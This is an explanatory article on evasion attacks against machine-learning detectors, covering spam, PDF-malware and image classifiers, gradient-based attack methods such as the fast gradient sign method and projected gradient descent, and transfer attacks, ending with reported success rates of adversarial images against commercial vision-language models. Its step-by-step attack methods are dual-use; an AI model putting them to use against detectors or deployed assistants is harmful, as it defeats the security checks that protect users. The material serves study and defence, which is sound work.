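# Evasion attacks on detection systems, and the risk to biometric, driving, medical and military uses

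## Detectors, thresholds and the aims of an evasion attack

An evasion attack is an attempt to make a trained detector reach a wrong decision by changing only its input, not its code or training. Examples include padding a spam advertisement with harmless words and pressing a moulded fake fingertip against a fingerprint reader. Researchers developed much of the subject on spam filters and malware detectors, but the same reasoning applies to face recognition gates, the cameras of self-driving cars, programs that look for disease in medical scans and military systems that pick out targets in images. The wider field, which also includes attacks on training and the theft of models, is called adversarial machine learning.

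### Scores and thresholds

A detector is a trained model that gives each input a score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise it lets the input pass. To compute the score, the detector first turns the raw input into features, which are measurements such as which words occur in an email or the pixel values of an image. It then combines the features into one number.

Spam filters are simple enough to show the whole process. In 2005 Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained two of them on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter, a standard design that treats every feature as a separate piece of evidence. Its score for an email with features $X_1, \dots, X_n$ is

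$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(X_i\mid \text{spam})}{P(X_i\mid \text{legit})}$$

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each later term is the weight of one feature, and there were just under 290,000 features, most of them words. A word has a positive weight, which raises the score, if it is more common in spam than in ordinary mail, and a negative weight, which lowers the score, if it is less common. A deep network calculates its score in a much longer way, but the final comparison is the same.

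Where to put the threshold is a separate choice, and moving it reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. In an invented example, testers present 1,000 real fingers and 100 fakes to a fingerprint reader. At one threshold the reader rejects 20 of the real fingers and accepts 10 of the fakes. At a stricter threshold it rejects 80 real fingers and accepts 4 fakes. Missed attacks have fallen from 10% to 4%, and false alarms have risen from 2% to 8%. The reader is no better at telling real fingers from fakes, since every finger still gets the same score as before. Whether the stricter setting is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does and how often fakes turn up. In the test, it turns away ten more real people for each extra fake it stops. At a door where one finger in 10,000 is fake, the same change in error rates would mean turning away about 10,000 more real people for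 each extra fake stopped.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) gave a spam filter one point for every email it classified correctly and deducted one for every spam email it let through. For every legitimate email it blocked, the filter lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on the run. With a penalty of 10, blocking an email gives a higher expected score than letting it through only when the odds that it is spam exceed (1 + 10) / (1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1. With a penalty of 1,000, the odds must exceed 500.5 to 1. On a collection of 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails, the filter missed 94, 124 and 165 spam emails at penalties of 10, 100 and 1,000, and blocked two, one and one legitimate emails.

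Then they simulated a spammer who knew the filter completely and could add up to 20 words to each message. All 481 spam emails got through at all three settings. So the error rates a designer measures and balances on ordinary inputs do not predict the error rates under attack.

The designer cannot stop a competent attacker by shifting the threshold again, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) explain in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013. A slight adjustment easily stops a crafted input that only just crosses the threshold. A sensible attacker therefore looks for the input that the detector misclassifies with the greatest confidence. Its score is then well within the range of scores for legitimate inputs, so a threshold strict enough to catch it would also catch a great many of them.

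### Evasion, poisoning and theft

An evasion attack targets a detector that has already been trained. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker slips corrupted examples into the training data so that the detector learns to make errors. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a review of the field's first decade, cites a 2008 experiment in which Blaine Nelson and colleagues trained a spam filter on spam stuffed with words from ordinary mail. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate email.

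An attacker who steals a model wants information and does not need the detector to make a wrong decision. The attacker sends the detector many inputs, records the answers and reconstructs the model from them. Similar methods recover a user's stored face or fingerprint template from some biometric systems.

These categories of attack overlap. A stolen copy of a detector is very useful for rehearsing an evasion attack. A backdoor attack combines poisoning with evasion, because the attacker poisons the training so that a small trigger, such as a mark on a stop sign, will cause a chosen error, then shows the trigger to the finished detector. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data.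 An evasion attack in the strict sense needs control of only the test data, which for a deployed system means whatever a member of the public can put in front of the sensor.

### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

A claim that a detector is secure means little until someone specifies the attacker. Biggio and Roli's threat model does this by describing the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. It grew out of a scheme that Barreno, Nelson and colleagues set out in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), with a program that watches a computer network for intruders in mind.

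The first part of an attacker's goal is the kind of harm intended. In an integrity attack, something gets past the detector while the system goes on working normally for everyone else. An availability attack makes the system useless to its legitimate users, for instance by causing so many errors that the administrator switches it off. A privacy attack extracts information about the model, its data or its users, a category missing from Barreno and colleagues' earlier grid. Attacks can be arranged in a table by the kind of harm and what the attacker controls. Biggio and Roli left two cells of this table empty. One was for availability attacks made through the input, where Vassilev and colleagues now list energy-latency attacks, which use inputs that make a model consume excessive time and power.

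| The attacker controls | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to the finished detector | Evasion | Energy-latency attacks | Model theft, recovery of users' data |
| Training data | Poisoning that lets chosen inputs through later, including backdoors | Poisoning that causes errors everywhere | (none listed) |

Two further choices complete the attacker's goal. An attack is targeted if it concerns a given set of inputs, or a given user or service, and indiscriminate if any will do. The attacker may also need a specific wrong answer or accept any wrong answer. A burglar who wants a camera to identify him as the finance director needs a specific error, while a fugitive who only wants to avoid recognition can be mistaken for anybody. The terminology can be confusing because many papers on deep networks, and the NIST taxonomy, use "targeted" for an attack that produces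 a chosen wrong class, whereas Biggio and Roli keep the two distinctions separate.

Attackers differ in how much they know about a detector's training data, features, learning algorithm and learned parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four. Few real attackers do, but assuming it helps a designer estimate the worst that could happen. A gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the type of algorithm, but has to gather similar data and train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the real one. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe the results.

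Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks with no knowledge of the target. An attacker knows that an image classifier's features are pixels, and that a classifier of animals was trained on pictures of animals. An attacker without such knowledge would fail. For example, adding code that never executes to a piece of malware does not help it evade a detector that classifies programs by their behavior when run.

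Lowd and Meek measured how many words a spammer must add to emails to get half of the blocked spam past a filter. A spammer with no access to the filters could choose words that were common in ordinary English text and rare in spam. This took about 112 words for a naive Bayes filter and 149 for a maximum entropy filter. If the spammer could send some 3,000 to 4,000 test emails and see which were blocked, the figures dropped to 59 and 20, and with more than 60,000 test emails they dropped to 29 and 9. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because real spammers had already been stuffing their emails with random words. Sending 60,000 test emails is reasonable for a spammer with ten million messages to deliver, but someone using a fake finger to get through a door has far fewer tries. A figure for a black-box attack therefore means little without the number of queries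 behind it.

Capability covers which changes are possible. Malware has to go on working after the attacker has disguised it. It is easy to add objects to a PDF file and hard to remove them without corrupting it. A spammer, as Dalvi and colleagues remark, will not alter an email until it no longer helps to sell the product. Biggio and Roli write the set of permitted versions of an input $x$ as $\Phi(x)$, and often define it by a maximum distance $d_{\max}$ between the original and the crafted input. With $\theta$ for what the attacker knows and $\mathcal{A}$ for how well a crafted input $x'$ serves the goal, the best evasion attack on a single input is the solution of

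$$\max_{x'\in\Phi(x)} \mathcal{A}(x',\theta)$$

A designer can compute an attack written this way, then recompute it with looser limits. Plotting the detector's performance against the strength of the attack gives a security evaluation curve. A detector that outperforms another on unaltered data can do worse than it under attack. On unaltered mail, Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same rate of false alarms, but it was the filter that nine words defeated. A defence can also work against weak attacks and fail against stronger ones. Biggio and Roli report a test on the iCub, a humanoid robot whose vision system recognised 28 objects such as cups and detergents. Rejecting any image far from the training examples protected the system against small perturbations but not larger ones, even though the altered pictures still looked nothing like the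 objects the system classified them as.

### The spam arms race and the three rules

Biggio and Roli condense their advice into three golden rules. "Know your adversary" means writing down the threat model. "Be proactive" means simulating the attacks that model implies before the system goes into use. "Protect yourself" means building defences against attacks that have happened and those that have not.

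The history of spam filtering shows what happens without these rules. Early filters looked for telltale words, so spammers misspelled those words and added innocent ones. In 2005 spammers began to put the whole message inside an attached picture, where text filters could not read it. Image spam flooded inboxes in 2006 and 2007, and defenders responded by storing signatures of known spam images and running text recognition on suspicious ones. Spammers then added random noise to their pictures, much as websites distort letters to keep spam robots out. Defenders trained new detectors on low-level visual features of the images. Image spam declined, and spammers moved on to other methods. Each side learned only from the other's last move, and a defender who works this way can never stop a new attack the first time it appears.

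In spam filtering, though, the evidence for acting in advance is weaker than the argument for it. Dalvi and colleagues built a filter to counter a spammer who adds words. Under attack, it missed 93, 123 and 164 spam emails at the three penalties, almost the same as the ordinary filter missed with no attack, and it blocked no legitimate mail. But the designers knew the spammer's costs and method, and the spammer did not know that the filter had changed. Lowd and Meek called such assumptions unrealistic. The only remedy they found effective was frequent retraining, which is reactive. Their attacks with test emails reduced the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and more than 99%. After retraining on mail that included the disguised spam, the filters blocked about as much as before the attack, and often slightly more.

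Biggio and Roli concede that reacting to attacks can sometimes be better than simulating them in advance. Reacting suits spam filtering because users label new examples every day and one unwanted email does little harm. A fingerprint lock gets no such feedback, since an intruder does not report the error, and the first successful attack on a car may cause an accident. The argument for simulating attacks is therefore much stronger for these systems than for spam filters, on which researchers developed it. Biggio and Roli also acknowledge that designers can simulate only the attacks that somebody has thought of.

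### Why the field did not begin in 2014

Research on evasion attacks began before 2014, though many papers date it to that year, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues presented their finding that tiny changes to a picture make a deep network misclassify it. Biggio and Roli call that dating a misconception. Tsutomu Matsumoto and colleagues fooled fingerprint systems with artificial fingers in 2002. Dalvi and colleagues published their analysis of spam filters in 2004, Lowd and Meek followed in 2005, and Barreno and colleagues drew up their taxonomy in 2006. In 2007 NIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, hosted a workshop on machine learning in adversarial environments.

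All the early attacks on spam filters exploited linear models, in which each feature has a fixed weight, and for some years researchers hoped that non-linear models would be safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a non-linear detector of malicious PDF files had succeeded for only 0.025% of the files, which they attributed to the model's complexity. Later that year, they and Biggio and colleagues published a paper that used the gradient of the score, the direction in which it changes fastest, to evade non-linear models and neural networks as well. The earlier attack was adequate only against linear models, so its failure had wrongly been taken as evidence that the detector was strong.

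Szegedy's group came to the same phenomenon from another direction, while trying to understand what deep networks learn. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter its label, and expected the background or the shape of the object to change. The changes were almost invisible, which caught the attention of computer vision researchers.

Biggio and Roli have a stake in the question, since some of the neglected early work is their own, but the publication dates and the NIST taxonomy support them. The taxonomy describes the spam attacks of 2004 as adversarial examples and credits the groups of Biggio and Szegedy with independent discoveries in 2013. A striking demonstration on images in 2014 then drew many more researchers to the subject. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers in two years, and Vassilev and colleagues put the number posted between 2021 and July 2024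 at more than 11,000.

The wrong date had practical consequences. Because Szegedy's group had looked for the smallest effective change, many later researchers assumed that a crafted input has to be as close as possible to the original. Looking for the smallest change is the right way to measure how sensitive a network is, but a poor way to test security, because a real attacker will use all the freedom the situation allows. At an unattended fingerprint reader, an attacker has a good deal of freedom. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2017 that several defences which had withstood minimal perturbations failed against high-confidence ones. Another defence, distillation, appeared in 2016. An attack defeated it by using a surrogate model, a technique that Biggio and colleagues had already demonstrated in 2013.

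## How a crafted input is computed when the model is known

An attacker who has a copy of the trained model can calculate its score for any input, so crafting an input becomes a search. Of all the versions of the input that the attacker could produce, which one does the model get most badly wrong? Biggio and Roli write the problem for a classifier that gives each class $i$ a score $f_i(x)$ and picks the class with the highest score. If $x$ is the original input and $k$ its true class, the attacker looks for the altered input $x'$ that solves

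$$\max_{x'}\Big(\max_{l\neq k} f_l(x') - f_k(x')\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x')\le d_{\max},\quad x_{\text{lb}}\preceq x'\preceq x_{\text{ub}}$$

The quantity in brackets is the margin of the strongest wrong class over the true one. It changes from negative to positive when the classifier becomes wrong, and the attacker keeps increasing it after that. $d_{\max}$ limits the overall size of the perturbation. The last condition gives every feature its own lower and upper bound. For a photograph, the bounds keep each pixel between 0 and 255. An attacker who can only put a sticker on an object sets both bounds to the original value for every pixel outside the sticker. For a PDF file, the lower bound is the number of objects already there, since the attacker can safely add objects but not remove them.

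An attacker who needs a specific wrong answer maximises $f_k(x')$ minus the highest of the other scores, where $k$ is the desired class. If the detector has only one score, the attacker lowers it as far below the threshold as the limits allow.

### A detector with four features

Take an invented linear detector with weights (0.8, −0.6, 0.3, 0.5) and a bias, or fixed starting value, of −0.7. It flags any input that scores above zero. For the input (0.9, 0.2, 0.7, 0.6) the score is

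$$0.8(0.9)-0.6(0.2)+0.3(0.7)+0.5(0.6)-0.7=0.41$$

so the detector flags it. To bring the score down, the attacker needs to know how it responds to each feature. The gradient is the list of these responses: for each feature, how fast the score rises as that feature increases. In a linear detector the gradient is just the list of weights, and it is the same for every input. The attacker should therefore lower the first, third and fourth features and raise the second.

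How much to change each feature depends on how the size of the total change is measured. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single feature, the $L_2$ distance is the straight-line distance, and the $L_1$ distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The table gives the smallest change under each measure that brings the score to zero, and a slightly larger change in the same direction evades the detector.

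| Measure to keep small | Best change to the four features | $L_\infty$ | $L_2$ | $L_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | −0.186, +0.186, −0.186, −0.186 | 0.186 | 0.373 | 0.745 |
| $L_2$ | −0.245, +0.184, −0.092, −0.153 | 0.245 | 0.354 | 0.673 |
| $L_1$ | −0.513, 0, 0, 0 | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.513 |

An $L_\infty$ limit caps the change to each feature separately, so the best attack changes every feature by the maximum allowed. The required shift in each feature is the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values, 0.41 / 2.2, or about 0.19. Under an $L_2$ limit, the best attack changes each feature in proportion to its weight. Under an $L_1$ limit, it changes only the feature with the largest weight, here the first, by 0.41 / 0.8, or about 0.51. Biggio and Roli describe how these attacks look on images: $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks resemble a slight blur over the whole picture,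 while $L_1$ attacks resemble salt-and-pepper noise.

A shift of 0.186 on a scale from 0 to 1 is easy to notice. Suppose instead that the detector has 10,000 features, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and the score is still 0.41. The absolute values of the weights add up to 100, so a shift of just over 0.0041 per feature is enough. If the features are pixels, that is about one grey level in 255. The straight-line distance between the original and altered inputs is 0.41, hardly more than in the small example, but the attacker has spread the change over so many pixels that nobody would see it.

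Random noise of the same strength would typically move this detector's score by about 0.004, a hundredth of what the attacker needs, because about half the shifts would raise the score and half would lower it. A detector can therefore pass every test with noisy images and still fail against a crafted perturbation no stronger than the noise.

### From one step to many

In a deep network the gradient differs from one input to the next, but it takes little computation to find. Training already uses backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers to find how the loss, a measure of the model's error, depends on each weight. An attacker uses the same procedure to find how the loss depends on each pixel.

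Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack with a single step, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker calculates the gradient of the loss $J$ for the correct label $y$, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the same amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases the loss:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

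Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. For a linear detector this is exactly the $L_\infty$ attack in the table. For a deep network it is an approximation, though often a good one. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which leaves the digits readable. A simple linear classifier then got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong, and a deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Changing the pixels of one photograph by the smallest step in an 8-bit image was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave it.

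A single step fails when the gradient at the starting point is a poor guide to what happens further away. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one:

1. Start at a random point within the permitted distance of the original input.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every feature a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss.
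4. If the result breaks a limit, replace it with the nearest point that respects all the limits. This is the projection. For an $L_\infty$ limit it just means trimming any feature that has moved too far.
5. Repeat until the loss stops rising, then start again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much the search's starting point matters. For each of several test images, they ran the search from 100,000 random starts. The searches ended at points far apart, but the final losses were all close together, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients will do much better than this one.

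They also conceded that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist where gradient searches do not find them. A detector may therefore be vulnerable even if an attack on it fails. Zarras et al. (2025), in *Testing the limits*, ran several standard attacks on five networks. Simpler networks sometimes resisted the attacks better than more complex ones, and the most effective attack depended on the network, so it is worth testing with more than one.

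### Small changes and confident errors

The minimum-change search common in papers on deep networks turns the problem round:

$$\min_{x'} d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\neq f(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the label the model chooses. In the four-feature example, this search stops at a shift of just over 0.186, with the score barely below zero. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.3 can bring the score down to −0.25. Lowering the threshold to −0.1 would catch the minimum-change input and miss the other one.

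Averaging the smallest perturbations over many images gives the change a typical image needs, but many images may need far less. Biggio and Roli prefer a security evaluation curve because it guarantees that performance will not drop by more than $\delta$ if the perturbation is no larger than $\epsilon$. That guarantee holds only for the attack used to draw the curve, since a better search could reduce performance further. A designer who knows roughly what an attacker can change can still use the curve to estimate the likely damage.

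### The iCub curves

In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) attacked the iCub robot's two-part vision system. A deep network, trained beforehand on other images, turns a picture of an object into 4,096 features, and a much simpler classifier uses them to name the object. Only the classifier learns when a person corrects the robot, because retraining the whole network would take too much computing power. The attack calculated gradients through both parts.

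The team compared three versions of the simple classifier, all of them support vector machines, which separate classes by the widest possible margin. The first was linear. The second used a radial basis function (RBF), which makes the score depend on how close an input is to stored training examples. The third was the RBF version with the rule that rejects inputs far from the training examples, after which the robot could ask a person for the answer.

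As the permitted $L_2$ perturbation grew, the accuracy of the linear and RBF versions fell at about the same rate. The version that could reject inputs lost accuracy more slowly in most tests, and its accuracy rose at very small perturbations. Melis and colleagues suggest that slight alterations moved the images into regions with no training examples nearby, where the rejection rule rejected them. Larger perturbations moved the features among those of a different object, where the rule no longer helped. Making the rule stricter improved security further, but the robot then misclassified more unaltered images.

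A test that used only minimum changes could have missed this, because it would have produced mostly inputs that the rule catches and made the defence look better than it was. The perturbations that defeated the defence were also small. Biggio and Roli note that changes to these images became barely visible only above an $L_2$ distance of 150 to 200. A distance of 200 spread evenly over the 49,152 colour values in each image changes each value by less than one grey level.

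To locate the weakness, Melis and colleagues altered each training image by an $L_2$ distance of 10, once at random and once in the direction given by the attack. The random change moved the network's features by 0.022 on average, while the crafted change moved them by 2.386, more than a hundred times as far. Repairing the simple classifier cannot solve the problem, because the deep network has already turned a tiny change in the image into a large change in the features. The team also computed an attack confined to the label on a detergent bottle, as a sticker would be, but tested it only as a digital image.

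### How nonlinear detectors lost their reputation

Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, tested the PDF detector that had seemed to confirm the safety of nonlinear models. The detector checked which of 6,087 structural elements a file contained. They trained it on 5,000 malicious and 5,000 harmless files. They then took the file that the detector classified as harmless with the highest confidence and copied all its features into the feature lists of 5,000 other malicious files.

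This mimicry attack cut the accuracy of a linear support vector machine to about 50%. Against a support vector machine with an RBF kernel, it raised the number of missed malicious files from 28 to 30. That is a success rate of 0.04%, not the 0.025% stated in the paper. Šrndić and Laskov also suggested that detectors that are harder to evade are harder to interpret. Decision trees were the easiest models to interpret but trivial to evade, while the RBF model was almost impossible to interpret.

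The attack probably failed because the altered files kept all their malicious features and so did not reach the harmless file's position in feature space. This hardly matters with a linear detector, because enough harmless features outweigh the malicious ones. An RBF machine classifies a file by its closeness to particular examples, so it may not classify a mixture of two files as harmless.

The gradient attack that Biggio and colleagues published later in 2013 used the detector's gradient to choose which features to change, instead of guessing which ones mattered. It targeted detectors that count about 100 keywords in a PDF file, with thresholds set for a 0.5% false alarm rate. The attack could add keywords but not remove them. Five to ten additions were enough to evade the linear support vector machine almost every time. The RBF version took more additions to evade, but its evasion rate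 rose in a similar pattern as keywords were added.

Neural networks at first seemed much safer. Far from the threshold their score was almost flat, so the gradient was close to zero and the search had no direction to follow. Biggio and colleagues solved this by adding a second term to the quantity $F$ that the attack tries to reduce:

$$F(x)=g(x)-\lambda\,p(x\mid\text{harmless})$$

Here $g$ is the detector's score, $p$ estimates how common files like $x$ are among harmless files, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The new term moves the search towards places where harmless files are common, even when the score itself gives no guidance. With it, the attack evaded neural networks and some of the RBF machines far more often. The networks had seemed safe because the search could not get started without the new term. Against the linear machine, the term hindered the attack by leading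 the search along a less direct path.

Šrndić and Laskov, the two researchers behind the original claim, used the same method themselves in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014). They attacked an online PDF scanner that used a random forest, a large set of decision trees with no usable gradient, so they computed the attack on a surrogate model, an RBF machine of their own. The attack moved all 100 malicious files well onto the harmless side of the surrogate's decision boundary, and the scanner's median score for them fell from 100% malicious to between 29% and 34%. Neither study tested the 2013 detector itself against gradient attacks. But both attacks succeeded against RBF machines, and the 2013 paper had attributed its detector's robustness to the RBF transformation.

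### Why such inputs exist

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that linearity explains why models that do so well on ordinary data have so many crafted inputs near that data. At the time, most researchers attributed these inputs to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. The argument generalizes the 10,000-feature example. If $n$ weights have an average size of $m$, shifting every feature by $\epsilon$ can change the score by $\epsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the number of features while the change to each one stays the same size. Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them to behave nearly linearly because that makes them easier to train.

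The success of a one-step attack and the vulnerability of models that really are linear both support this view. A linear classifier trained to tell threes from sevens had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary inputs and 99% under the attack.

Many networks consist of a huge number of linear pieces joined together. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the exact pieces along the line from an image to its crafted version and found that this line crosses many of them, more than lines in random directions tend to. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. It does if the assumption is that the network is exactly linear around an image. The finding is less decisive against approximate linearity, because many short pieces with similar slopes can still add up to something close to a straight line. Another difficulty for the linear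 explanation is that some of the perturbations Mądry and colleagues found pointed against the original gradient, and the match with the gradient got worse as the perturbations grew.

Near-linearity also does not explain why a network should give weight to patterns that people cannot see. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed an answer in 2019, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. According to the summary in *Ignition Phase* (2025), training data contain features that predict the label well but are fragile, and many of them mean nothing to a person. A faint texture that goes with pictures of cats would be an example. Training only for accuracy encourages a model to use such a texture because it is a real regularity in the data, but an attacker can reverse it without changing anything a person would notice.

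If this is right, making it harder for a model to use fragile features should make it more robust. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) tested a version of this by compressing images into components that each depend on only a few pixels. Classifiers built on these components lost accuracy more gradually under attack than classifiers built on ordinary components, and stayed competitive on unaltered images. The result fits the theory, but it also fits the linear explanation, since an attacker has fewer small changes to add up when each component depends on few pixels.

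A more recent proposal attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap, so that changing one disturbs others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) makes this claim in reply to Ilyas and colleagues.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) describes an experiment that helps to separate the two ideas, using small models and artificial data in which the researchers had made exactly 70 features fragile. Models trained on crafted inputs dropped exactly those 70 at every level of sparsity (how rarely features are active) tested. At two of these levels, an ordinary model had room for every feature and dropped none, but the model trained on crafted inputs still dropped the 70. Lack of space cannot explain this, which favours fragile features over crowding. But because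 the researchers put the fragile features there themselves, the experiment cannot show how many such features real photographs contain.

The remaining explanation concerns regions where a model has no training data. Training penalises errors on the examples provided, and Biggio and colleagues point out that this leaves the score almost unconstrained elsewhere. A model can label a large empty region "harmless" without increasing its training error, and an attacker can steer an input into that region. The iCub curves support this explanation for small perturbations, which the rejection rule often caught, but not for larger ones.

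Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how large these regions are. They started from images of random noise and followed the gradient until a network assigned them to a chosen class, such as cat, with at least 90% confidence. Then they estimated in how many independent directions the resulting images varied. The maximum was 3,072, the number of colour values in each image. Real photographs of a single class varied in about 10 directions by this measure, while the images that an ordinary network accepted as that class varied in about 3,060.

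A region with that many dimensions passes close to almost every image. In a simplified model where the region is an ellipsoid, the expected squared distance from a random image to the region is about 500 if the region has few dimensions and about 50 if it has all 3,072. For comparison, the expected squared distance between two random images is about 512. If the region that a network labels "cat" passes close to every picture of a dog or an aeroplane, a small change to any of those pictures is enough to move it into the "cat" region. Salvatore and colleagues found the same pattern in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and the regions were just as large for a string of gibberish as for "a photo of a bedroom".

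Across 18 networks, smaller regions correlated with greater resistance to attack, as the theory predicts, but the two measurements are not fully independent. The search starts from random noise, so if images the network confidently labels "cat" lie close to every starting point, the images collected will vary in nearly as many directions as the noise does. The measured dimension therefore partly reflects how close the region is to the starting points. Even the most robust networks still accepted images that varied in far more directions than real photographs do, and this finding does not depend on the correlation.

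## Attacking an unknown model through a real sensor

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker has a copy of the model and can set every pixel it receives. Someone standing in front of a camera usually has neither advantage. They have to find a perturbation without seeing the model, and it has to stay mostly intact after passing through a printer, the air and a lens.

### Surrogates and transfer

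An attacker who does not know the target model usually computes the attack on a surrogate model and hopes that it transfers to the target. The surrogate may use the same type of algorithm as the target, or a different one if the target's algorithm is unknown or too hard to attack directly. Biggio and Roli credit Biggio and colleagues with the first experiment to show transfer, a 2013 study in which the surrogate used the same algorithm as the target but was trained on different data.

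The detector with 10,000 features in the previous section helps explain why an imperfect surrogate can be good enough. An attacker who knew the sign of every weight had to shift each feature by just over 0.0041. If a surrogate has the right sign for only 75% of the weights, three quarters of the shifts lower the score and one quarter raise it, so the attack has half its former effect. Doubling the shift to 0.0082, about two grey levels in 255, restores the full effect. With 60% of the signs right, the attacker needs about five grey levels. At 50%, the surrogate is no better than random guessing and the attack fails.

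This supports Biggio and Roli's point that no attacker has zero knowledge, since a model trained on roughly the right kind of data is likely to get more than half the signs right.

### What each piece of knowledge is worth

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the US research organisation RAND, measured how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker knows less. The target was a convolutional network, a design that looks for local patterns in an image. It correctly classified 73% of unaltered photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. The researchers attacked it with the fast gradient sign method at five levels of knowledge.

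| What the attacker has | Fall in accuracy, in points | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the trained parameters | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

The last attacker collected a separate set of training images and guessed the architecture wrong, but the attack still left the network's accuracy not far above the 10% expected from random guessing. Blurring this attacker's training images to imitate a different camera weakened the attack by only 2 percentage points. The difference in effect between knowing the architecture and knowing the data is too small to show which matters more.

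These figures probably understate how much an attacker loses by not knowing the model. The model was small and old, and it scored 73% on a dataset where good networks now exceed 99%. The attacker who didn't know the architecture guessed another convolutional network with half as many layers, which is similar to the target. The attack also used only one step, and one-step attacks gain little from having the right model.

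Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them on 1,000 photographs. They computed most of the attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and let each colour value change by up to 16 levels out of 255. The one-step attack fooled ResNet-50 itself on 49.2% of the images and VGG-16, another convolutional network, on 54.6%.

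Taking ten smaller steps raised the success rate on ResNet-50 to 99.6% but cut it to 36.5% on VGG-16. The attack succeeded with only 7.5% of the images against a vision transformer, a newer design that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. The ten-step search had overfitted to ResNet-50, exploiting quirks that the other models did not share.

Many of the later methods try to prevent this by calculating the gradient for many altered copies of the image, or at many nearby points, and following the direction that works for most of them. The best method in the comparison does both, and it fooled the vision transformer 90.6% of the time without using that model to compute the attack. Wang and colleagues found that several newer methods did worse than an older one, which they blame on unfair comparisons in the original papers.

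Success also depends on which model the attack is computed on and which model it targets. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) describes attacks on models that match pictures with captions. An attack on caption search computed on one version of CLIP succeeded 83.5% of the time against another version of CLIP, but only 32.0% of the time against ALBEF, a separate model. An attack may also transfer much better from one model to another than in the opposite direction. A single transfer rate is therefore a poor predictor of how well an attack will work against a different target.

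### Transfer to commercial vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, are harder targets. The commercial ones return only text, and they may differ a good deal from any model an outsider can download. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) attributes the weaker results of direct transfer to this larger gap. In *ADVEDM* (2025), two attacks lost about 20% and 30% of their success when moved from a gray-box setting to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5.

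More recent attacks transfer better. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) tried to make three commercial models describe one picture as if it showed the contents of another. They computed the perturbations on eight image-processing networks with public parameters. To decide where to concentrate the perturbations, they covered parts of each picture and observed how an open model's description changed. A second version of the attack used the commercial model itself for this step, which took 121 queries per image. Each test used 100 pairs of pictures.

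| Attack and test | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No queries to the target | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| 121 queries to the target | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 121 queries, stricter definition of success | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 121 queries, a quarter of the perturbation | 26% | 11% | 1% |

Four older methods mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time. On GPT-5 and Gemini, two newer methods did about as well as the new attack, but on Claude they succeeded only 9% and 20% of the time.

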